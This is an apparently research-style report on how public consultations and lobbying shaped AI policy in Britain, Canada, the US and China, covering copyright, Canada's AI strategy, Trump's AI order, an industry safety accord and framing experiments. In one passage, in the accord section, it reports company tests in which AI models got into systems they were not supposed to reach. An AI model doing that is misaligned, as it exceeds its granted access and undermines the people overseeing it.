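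Only 3% of respondents supported option 3, and 10% supported leaving the law unchanged. *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, puts support for compulsory licensing at 88%. That figure may come from an earlier count that left out emails, since the three percentages add up to 101% even without option 2. Many respondents used the same template, so the percentages partly measure how well the opponents organised.

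The opponents had a strong practical argument that opting out everywhere could be impossible, since a photographer's pictures may appear on hundreds of websites that the photographer doesn't control. Respondents using one widely used template warned that small creators would be the least likely to reserve their rights and the most exposed to competition from AI. Several AI developers disliked option 3 because they thought that if opting out were easy, so many people would do it that the exception would be of little use. The government came to accept that it couldn't predict whether opting out would be easy or difficult. An easy opt-out might have meant that option 3 changed very little, while a difficult one would have made it work much like the broad exception in option 2.

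Some technology groups did support the proposal. TechUK, a trade association, said some of its members saw it as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive, and Google backed a modified version. But developers can train models in whichever country has the most convenient laws. Large AI companies told the government that they trained theirs outside Britain, and even a generous exception might not have persuaded them to move that training to Britain.

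### The artists' campaign and the retreat

Well-known artists campaigned against the proposal during the government's consultation. The MP Caroline Dinenage mentioned two of the most famous critics, Elton John and Paul McCartney, in an interview, ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026). On the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians released a nearly silent album, recorded in empty studios, to suggest what the proposal would do to their work.

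The campaigners also had a chance to change the law through a government bill on the use of data. Members of the House of Lords, led by the film director Beeban Kidron, repeatedly voted to add transparency duties for AI companies, but the House of Commons, where the government had a majority, kept removing them. The two houses eventually compromised. Ministers would have to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on copyright and AI within nine months of the Act's passage on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). The government published both on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

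In that report, the government dropped option 3 as its preference. It cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI industry and in other countries. Slaughter and May note that the government had earlier admitted that stating a preference was a mistake.

This is the clearest case of responsiveness among the five. The government had a public position, most respondents rejected it, and the government cited their views as one reason for abandoning it. But the consultation alone may not have been enough to change the policy. Ministers were also losing votes in the Lords and facing criticism from celebrities, and the economic case for the exception proved weak. Officials might have cited the responses partly because they would rather appear to listen to the public than to give in to pressure.

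The artists also won less than the retreat suggests. On the main dispute, they kept the existing law but did not get the stronger one that most of them had asked for. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose what they had used for training, and the creative industries wanted this to be compulsory. The government offered to develop best practice with industry and keep the case for legislation under review, but declined to intervene in the licensing market. It did propose to end copyright protection for works made entirely by computer, a change supported by most people who answered that question.

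Little had changed by late 2026. In *Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied on 27 August, again promising to look at best practice. After Andy Burnham broke up the technology department that summer, it wasn't clear who was in charge of the issue. On 13 October Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister to find out. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked about a consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces that the government had planned for the summer, and about a promised taskforce on labelling AI-made content.

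The courts may settle some of the argument before ministers do. In 2025 the High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an illegal copy of Getty Images' photographs, because nobody had shown that the model contained them. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The title suggests that some of those questions would remain open whichever side won.

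### Canada's 30-day sprint

Canada consulted the public on its whole national AI strategy through an online survey open from 1 to 31 October 2025, less than half the time Britain allowed for its consultation on copyright. More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, according to *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the industry ministry, ISED. They gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, so the average respondent answered fewer than six.

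Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, also appointed a task force of 28 experts. Judging by the main jobs listed in the summary, 12 worked for companies or investors, or as business advisers, and three more led groups that represent or support technology entrepreneurs. Eight came from universities. The other five included a researcher at a public employees' union, the head of a First Nations technology council and an executive at LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. No member came from a civil liberties or human rights group.

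More than 160 organisations and experts protested in an open letter that October. In BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, which the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association published, they made three demands:

- extend the deadline to 2 February 2026
- appoint a more representative task force
- rewrite the survey, which they considered biased towards business.

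The survey questions partly support their complaint. Fourteen of the 26 were about research, adopting AI, selling it and building up Canadian AI companies, while three were about safety and public trust. One was about what support would help Canada's leading companies "own the podium". According to the ministry's summary, respondents still raised other concerns, including job losses, bias, environmental damage and the use of creative work without permission.

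The government did not extend the public deadline. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and are especially hard for civil society groups, small businesses and busy individuals to meet. The ministry called the consultation the largest in its history, but the number of responses doesn't show who was left out.

### What the AI-written summary left out

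Officials used AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes, and used some of the output directly in the published summary. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and aimed for the models to categorize at least 90% of answers correctly. At 90%, the models would have miscategorized about 6,460 of the 64,600 answers. These errors could hide a minority view if the models tended to miscategorize unusual answers, but would hardly matter if they were random. The ministry consulted outside researchers about this problem and released the survey data so that others could check it.

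The officials used the same method on the task force's 32 reports. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor who studies technology policy, compared those reports with the government's summary and found that the summary smoothed over disagreements. For example, some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. The summary presented trust and regulation as goals that everybody shared. Geist also found that it largely avoided some experts' criticisms of the government's slow purchasing and reliance on grants.

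Geist had used AI to summarise the reports too, so part of the contrast might have come from different models and instructions. But a reporter for BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, read all 348 pages and reached a similar conclusion. *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* describes ideas that varied widely and sometimes conflicted. BetaKit had also complained in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the official summary rarely showed how many people held a view.

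British officials received almost the same number of responses as Canada, read each one, and took nearly 13 months to publish their full report. Canada published its summary in about three months. Its faster method might have been good enough if the Canadian government had said how many respondents supported each proposal and where the experts disagreed.

### The rival consultation and the strategy

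The critics refused to take part in the official process and ran their own People's Consultation on AI in early 2026. They gave local groups a guide for holding small discussions at work, in schools and elsewhere. The consultation drew 65 submissions, which the organisers sent to Prime Minister Mark Carney and two ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Muslim lawyers asked for human rights assessments of public AI systems and openness about how AI is used in policing and immigration. Another group suggested taxing companies that profit from adopting AI.

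The boycott drew attention to the consultation's faults, but it also kept answers from the critics' members out of the data that officials were analysing. The ministry did receive separate papers from non-government organisations, some of which made similar demands for independent audits and protection of marginalised groups.

Carney announced the strategy on 4 June 2026. In ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon wrote that it "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". Several measures do resemble what respondents requested:

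| Respondents' request | The June 2026 strategy |
|---|---|
| Certification of AI systems according to risk | A certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products |
| AI education, including through libraries | A national literacy programme that works with public libraries |
| Stronger privacy protection | A promise of new privacy legislation |
| Consent and payment for creators | A $50 million programme to help creators use AI "on their own terms" |

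The last row is a weak match because a grant to work with AI does not pay anyone for past use of their work.

The strategy's largest targets were economic. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and forecasts up to 250,000 new jobs. It did not announce a general AI law (Fasken, *Canada's National AI Strategy*, 2026). Critics told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that the plan put too much emphasis on adoption and too little on safety. Most of its safeguards lacked detail or were due later. Geist (2026) had expected more after such a long wait and called the result "AI Strategy 1.0".

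The government's language had changed, though. The open letter quoted Solomon as wanting to move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm, whereas the strategy made protecting Canadians the first of its six pillars and called trust its "north star". The consultation may have contributed to this change, but so may opinion polls, since the strategy cites figures showing that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may also have played a part. Canadians learned afterwards that OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account without telling the police. Nobody outside the government can say what the 11,300 responses changed, because it had published no draft strategy before October 2025.

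### Which conditions went with change

| Consultation | Duty to respond | Time allowed | Published reasons | Organised opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | None | 9 weeks | Yes, with replies to some submissions | No prominent campaign | Guardrails proposed in 2024 and dropped in 2025 |
| United States, 2024 | Presidential order to consult and report | 5 weeks | For the advice, but not for the effect of comments | No single campaign | Advice against immediate limits on open models |
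| Colombia, 2024 | None specific to the roadmap | 9 days | A general statement | None known | No visible change |
| Britain, 2024–25 | Duty to publish a report, added after comments closed | 10 weeks | Yes | Artists, media companies and members of the Lords | Preferred option dropped, with no new protection |
| Canada, 2025 | None | 31 days | A general summary | Open letter, boycott and rival consultation | Some overlap with responses, but the critics' demands failed |

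The two governments that allowed the most time, Britain and Australia, also changed their plans most clearly in response. Extra time probably helped people organise and prepare better submissions. But a government that is willing to change its plans may also be more willing to set a long deadline, so the deadline may have had little effect.

The number of responses mattered much less, since Canada and Britain each received more than 11,000 and the results were very different. A legal duty doesn't guarantee change either. Parliament required British ministers to explain themselves but left them free to keep their preferred option. That duty also resulted from the opposition, because campaigners' allies in the House of Lords forced the compromise that created it.

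Organised opposition seems to have helped most where it came with some power over the government. British artists were fighting one specific proposal while a bill on a related subject was before Parliament, and their supporters in the Lords could delay that bill. The artists were also famous and backed by an important industry. Canadian civil liberties groups objected to an entire process, had no bill to delay and chose not to take part. British rights holders count as outside critics if they have no stake in AI companies, but many are businesses with their own lawyers and lobbyists, so their success is consistent with the American finding that business commenters have the most influence.

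Stopping a change also appears easier than winning a new protection. British creators stopped an exception they disliked but didn't get compulsory transparency. Australians who wanted binding safeguards got a detailed proposal, but the government dropped it when the minister and its priorities changed. The pattern is tentative, with only five cases, but it makes sense because leaving the law unchanged takes no legislation.

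Britain may also look more responsive than the others partly because it announced a preference and then publicly abandoned it. Canadian or American officials might have changed their minds just as much in private. The British government now regards announcing its preference as a mistake. If it doesn't announce one next time, its critics will find it harder to tell whether they influenced the policy.

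## How drafts changed before they were issued

Britain's retreat on copyright was easy to trace because ministers had announced their preferred option before anyone commented. Researchers can trace other changes in a similar way when they obtain a draft. A draft shows what officials were prepared to do on a particular date, which researchers can't learn just by matching comments to policy. If a clause changes soon after someone objects to it, there are fewer possible explanations for the change, though officials may have reconsidered the clause independently.

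The American cases are weaker evidence because they depend on leaks and unnamed officials. Whoever leaks a draft chooses which version the public sees, and that version can't show what officials had already taken out. People who describe private negotiations anonymously may exaggerate what their own side achieved, and several news outlets may rely on the same person. It helps to separate what is documented (in a published text or a statement on the record), what is reported (by a named outlet that doesn't identify its sources) and what is inferred from the other two.

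### From Mythos to the cancelled signing

The events that led to Trump's order of 2 June 2026 began with Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic.

- April: Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) recounts.
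- The following weeks: Officials considered stricter options. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated the idea of licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. On 6 May the government announced new voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but later took the announcement down without explanation, according to CIO Dive.
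- 19 May (reported): The White House showed a draft order to selected industry representatives two days before the planned signing.
- 20 May (reported): Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the order's contents from a summary that a source had shared.
- 20 to 21 May (reported): Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks each spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* attributes this to *The Washington Post*.
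- 21 May (documented): Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it "could have been a blocker", as The Washington Times (2026) reported.
- 22 May (documented): Politico published the leaked draft.
- 1 June (reported): Trump, Sacks and White House staff discussed the order again, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.
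- 2 June (documented): Trump signed it without a public ceremony.

Leaks can mislead researchers about how a draft changed. Axios reported on 20 May that developers would share their models "at least 90 days" before public release, but the draft asked for access for *up to* 90 days before a model went to other trusted partners. A researcher who compared the final order with the Axios report would think that officials had changed a minimum to a maximum, even though the draft already contained a maximum.

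### Who objected, and to what

Published accounts give the most detail about Sacks, a venture capitalist who was no longer officially Trump's AI adviser but still attended briefings on the order. He reportedly indicated at first that he wouldn't oppose voluntary testing. He then told Trump that it could work as a licensing system in practice, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which reproduces the draft in full, cites Politico as reporting that Sacks also argued that companies were already cooperating with the government and that federal review could slow them down and help China.

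AI companies complained that 90 days was too long for such a fast-moving industry, people familiar with the discussions told WIRED for *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), from the marketing news site PPC Land, mentions further worries that the review might stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that ran their own safety tests, and that the Treasury seemed an odd choice to help evaluate AI. The same article says that Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed parts of the order, while OpenAI reportedly supported it.

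Politico also attributed the cancellation to some chief executives being unable to attend and planning to send deputies. Trump's remarks to reporters suggest that the objections mattered more than attendance. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, which was close to what Sacks had reportedly told him the night before. But Trump had been making that argument about AI regulation for more than a year, so he could have made it without hearing it from Sacks.

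### What changed in the text

The leaked draft is almost identical to the signed order, which AGORA reproduces as the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. The Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult, but only through the head of NIST, who was already on the list. The other differences are copy edits, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government".

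A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause that rules out compulsory licences, and that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. Both terms were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, and the licence clause had the same wording. Sacks and Baasch may have won these terms earlier, but they can't have resulted from the objections that stopped the signing.

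Sacks had objected to a 90-day period, and the next version shortened it to 30 days. He then publicly called the change a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the objections caused the change. CSIS infers that the change was a compromise between officials worried about national security and others more sympathetic to the industry. Both explanations could be true, since Trump's advisers could have used the companies' complaints to support a position they already held.

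Observers disagreed about which side had done better. CSIS concluded that people who wanted faster AI development were still in charge. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was surprised that Trump had signed nearly the same text he had rejected. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Ball describing the shorter period as a very small concession and the order as a significant loss for Sacks's side. The two views start from different baselines. Companies gained something compared with the May draft, but security officials gained more compared with having no order at all, which had looked likely for several days.

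The reduction may also matter less than it appears. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst quoted in the same post, pointed out that the order sets no firm deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered, or to advise on which partners may have it after the 30 days. A developer that wants the government's cooperation could wait well over a month.

### Whether critics saw the draft

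The published accounts name no outside critic who received the draft from the White House before Politico published it. Critics may have seen it privately, but the only outsiders known to have had it were industry representatives. From 22 May anyone could read it, which left critics 11 days to object before Trump signed, but the White House had not asked for comments and was still negotiating with Sacks.

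Some of Trump's own supporters pressed for stricter terms. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to urge him to sign the order and to ask for more government oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. Bannon and Amy Kremer, a conservative activist, wanted a mandatory system, according to The Next Web's *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week*. Trump did issue an order, and their pressure may have helped to revive it, but the one important term that changed after the draft leaked went against what they wanted.

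Critics had even less opportunity to influence the confidential framework that officials then developed with AI companies. In their September letter, ARI and the other signatories asked Trump to publish it, but accepted that he might have good reasons to withhold parts. They wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure, partly because Congress was considering its own rules for frontier models.

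### Who wrote the White House Accord

Zuckerberg circulated the draft of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to unnamed people who spoke to two news outlets. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to the state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that it came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a text to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped win the executives' support.

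Gold relied on one main source and two others who confirmed the story. Politico then spoke to five people, two of whom said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Some of these sources could be the same people. Still, the accounts agree that an executive whose company would have to keep the promises wrote much of the first version.

Trump had already telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August about a proposed national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's preference for light regulation, but did not ask him to drop the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which cites Business Insider. The published accounts don't establish whether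 Zuckerberg proposed the accord to avoid a stronger regulator. The timing is consistent with that motive, but the accord leaves room for later legislation.

Six executives signed the accord for their companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (which the White House later listed as SpaceX) and Huang for Nvidia. Trump signed as president. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, also develop AI models. Neither signed, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch.

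### What the companies promised, and by when

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. The accord set no dates for these controls, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the Super Intelligence Force.

| Layer | Promise of 29 September | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
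| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

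The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump said that about ten people would watch over the arrangement and that he would name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. He did not mention consulting anyone else at that point.

Even some signatories treated the accord as incomplete. Amodei said ways to address the technology's risks were "still under discussion", and both he and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Sacks was more satisfied, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, Basu reported.

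### The case for voluntary promises and the problem of enforcing them

Speed is the best argument for a voluntary agreement. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, whereas an agency rule usually takes months or years and Congress may never pass a law. There was good reason to act quickly in the summer of 2026, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models got into systems they weren't supposed to reach. Companies also know their own models better than officials do, and they can revise a promise more easily than an agency can revise a regulation.

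A voluntary system can also lead to a compulsory one. The accord says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. If the audits work, Congress would have a tested model to copy. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), said of the June order that voluntary practices tend to become expected, then standard and finally mandatory. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations thought American developers would probably take part in the June testing programme, if only to avoid more intrusive rules later.

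The main objection is that the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Each company can choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. If the auditor finds a serious fault and the board does nothing, the accord gives the government no power to intervene. As McDonogh argued about the June framework, careful companies will join and receive official approval, while careless ones can decline without consequences.

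The December deadlines help a little, because on 1 January 2027 journalists and critics can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. It will be much harder for them to judge whether the audit is any good. Consumer protection law may provide another check, since American regulators can act against companies that deceive the public, but a company could avoid that risk by saying very little about its compliance.

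The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* argues that such schemes aren't really voluntary, because no large developer would dare to refuse. The government has shown that it can hurt a company in other ways. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Officials might use similar pressure to make companies keep their promises. But they would decide when to apply it, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, and critics would have no right to demand or challenge it.

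### China's generative AI measures of 2023

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. It issued the final version with six other government bodies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Both texts are public, so researchers can compare them.

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
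|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services to the public, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use by companies and institutions |
| Accuracy of output | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
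| Prohibited output | Providers must prevent it from recurring within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Required before any service to the public | Required for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Providers must require real names | No such clause, though other laws may require it |
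| Profiling | Providers must not build profiles of users from what they type | No such ban, but a new ban on collecting unnecessary personal information |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine |

Several of these changes turned a guarantee into a duty to try, which made the measures much more practical because no developer could guarantee that everything a language model produced was true. Under the exemption for research and internal use, a company could develop a model without following the measures until it offered the model to the public.

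The regulator did not soften its political requirements, so providers still had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that might undermine state power. The narrower rule on security assessments probably made little difference to public chatbots, since almost any of them could influence opinion.

Scholars generally agree that companies and academics took part in the debate, but not on how much they affected the result. Chinese legal scholars had publicly criticised the draft's demand for accuracy as unrealistic. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the party and ministries draw on ideas and criticism from academics, think tanks and technology companies before they settle a rule. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang gives more weight to what the leadership wanted. She argues that the final measures offered the public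 little protection and mainly signalled to the industry that the leadership favoured growth.

Two other factors make it harder to attribute the changes to the comments. On 28 April, while the consultation was still open, the Communist Party's Politburo called for more attention to developing general-purpose AI, as well as to preventing its risks. The regulator also issued the final text jointly with other bodies, including those responsible for economic planning, science and industry, which had their own reasons to want looser rules. Outsiders can see which clauses the regulator softened, but they can't tell who persuaded it, because it published neither the comments nor an explanation of its changes.

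### Timing, secrecy and the power to object

The most effective objections to the June order seem to have come in the last day or so before the planned signing, from people who could speak to the president directly. Critics could read the text only after that. They had no chance to influence the accord, because Trump published it after the companies had signed. Chinese citizens and companies had a month to comment on a public draft. That gave them better access to the text than Americans had in either case, but criticizing the state's political controls would have been risky and almost certainly useless.

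Secrecy also limits how much influence researchers can detect. If nobody had leaked the May draft, the 30-day period would look like the administration's own choice. Zuckerberg may have had more influence over the accord than anyone had over the June order, but no draft of the accord is public, so researchers can't compare one with the final text. A study that only counted changes between drafts would also miss the influence of whoever wrote the first one.

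Companies could object effectively because the American and Chinese governments both needed something from them. American officials needed their consent, as in 2023, and Chinese officials wanted domestic companies to compete with American ones. Bannon and his allies could offer Trump political support, which may have helped get an order signed, but the order didn't need their cooperation to work.

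The American evidence fits the prediction that companies win more changes to drafts than critics do, although some of the changes they seemed to win were already in the draft. It is weaker evidence that companies succeed by supplying technical material. Sacks reportedly argued that a review would slow developers down, help China and perhaps become compulsory, which he could explain in a short conversation.

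## Surveys and experiments on whether frames and comments persuade

David Sacks reportedly told Trump that reviewing AI models could help China, and within a day Trump called off signing his order. Nobody can know whether a different argument would have had the same effect, because Trump made that decision only once. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people different descriptions of AI. If the groups' responses differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions probably caused the difference. Researchers have run such experiments on American legislators and members of the public. Other researchers have asked former regulators which comments they found useful.

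### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets politicians to pay attention to AI. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions. Each version emphasised either technological competition or ethics, and contained a story, expert information or, for comparison, only background on the think tank. One story was about US-China rivalry. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

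The researchers measured engagement by counting the offices that clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if five in every 100 offices had responded to the comparison email, between six and seven would have responded to a story. Legislators in each party engaged as much with the ethical emails as with the economic ones.

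The email experiment is good evidence that a rights-and-harms frame can get as much attention as an economic one. But a click doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and the person who clicked may have been an assistant rather than the legislator. The emails also went out about a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had settled views on AI. Daniel Schiff later surveyed 129 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* because it was no longer clear that AI policy would stay bipartisan, and the two parties might respond differently to the same emails today.

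Ministry staff might respond differently again. State legislators deal with many subjects, often with little help, and can take up a cause because of one memorable story. An official who works on AI full time has probably heard the story already, and has to follow the minister's priorities. In the experiment, legislators in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which suggests that specialists would be harder to interest. But legislators in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more, which suggests the opposite, since a national ministry usually has more staff than any state legislature.

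### Arms races and common humanity

An early experiment on the public came from Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told all their respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The other three groups each read a short news article:

- The first article said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official.
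- The second warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The articles mostly made little difference, but the one quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27% without explaining whether this refers to the average score or the share of people who agreed. The version quoting Hawking carried the same warning and had no clear effect, so the Musk result may depend on the messenger or the exact wording, or it could be due to chance. Three articles and two questions make six comparisons. If these were independent and no article had any effect, there would still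 be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would pass the usual test for significance.

The experiment shows that further arguments about a race changed few minds. It can't show what happens when a government starts talking about a race, because even the comparison group had just read about one. Most people didn't see the two policies as opposites. The correlation between their answers to the two questions was −0.05, close to zero.

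Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether the name of the technology matters. They asked 2,000 Americans whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" need careful management. They found that 82% agreed, with no reliable difference between the three terms (*Appendix C*). This is a small reason to doubt that renaming AI "Super Intelligence" will change public opinion much, although "superintelligence" sounds more dramatic than "robots" and might have a larger effect.

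### Newer experiments on hope and fear

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies for AI adoption. This is the closest recent result to the prediction that a hopeful economic frame weakens protections, though the positive messages were about environmental benefits rather than economic growth.

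In an older experiment, Wilson, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read a text describing AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read one describing it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures alone had no effect, even ones of menacing AIs from films. Since the main comparison was between an optimistic text and a frightening one, it's hard to tell whether the first raised support or the second lowered it.

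Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested rights advocates' complaint that talk of future disasters distracts people from immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

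This null result deserves some weight because the sample was large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, but it addresses only part of the complaint. People can worry about two things at once, but a government institute has a limited budget, so Britain's AI Security Institute could stop focusing on bias even if the British public cared about it as much as before.

Campaigners may mobilise more people by emphasising immediate harms than existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. But people with the potential to be mobilised may not go on to attend a meeting or write to a minister, and a message that works on voters may have little effect on an official who has to draft a rule.

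It's also unclear whether fear makes people want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI tended to support its military use more, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers did not vary how AI was described, so this is only a correlation. People could reasonably want strict rules for AI companies and also want their own army to have the technology. If so, a security frame might increase support for both.

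### Polls about beating China

Poll results appear to differ on how much Americans care about competition with China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly matches the White House's description of a race for dominance. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Part of the gap may come from the response options, since RAND used a scale from 0 to 10 and Pew used phrases.

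In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters surveyed in April 2026 chose stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, most also wanted stricter rules, even if they made American companies somewhat less competitive. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were less keen than Democrats.

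Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes another poll with a similar result. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with a strong interest in copyright, paid for the poll. A sponsor can influence a result through the choice of questions, but the Change Research polls make this result easier to believe.

These answers can all be sincere, because a person may think American leadership is important and safety more important. Similarly, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents often saw no conflict between investment and cooperation. An official can claim that the public supports the race by quoting only polls about leadership, and a critic can claim that it doesn't by quoting only polls that weigh leadership against safety. Forced-choice questions have a weakness too, because they assume that stricter rules would help China, which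 the two sides dispute.

### What people expect from governments

Many people want their government to regulate AI even though they don't trust it much. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged imaginary regulatory schemes whose features varied at random so that researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. People generally preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. In the same survey, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but trust in government made no significant difference. People who think their government is slow or clumsy may still prefer it to companies checking their own products.

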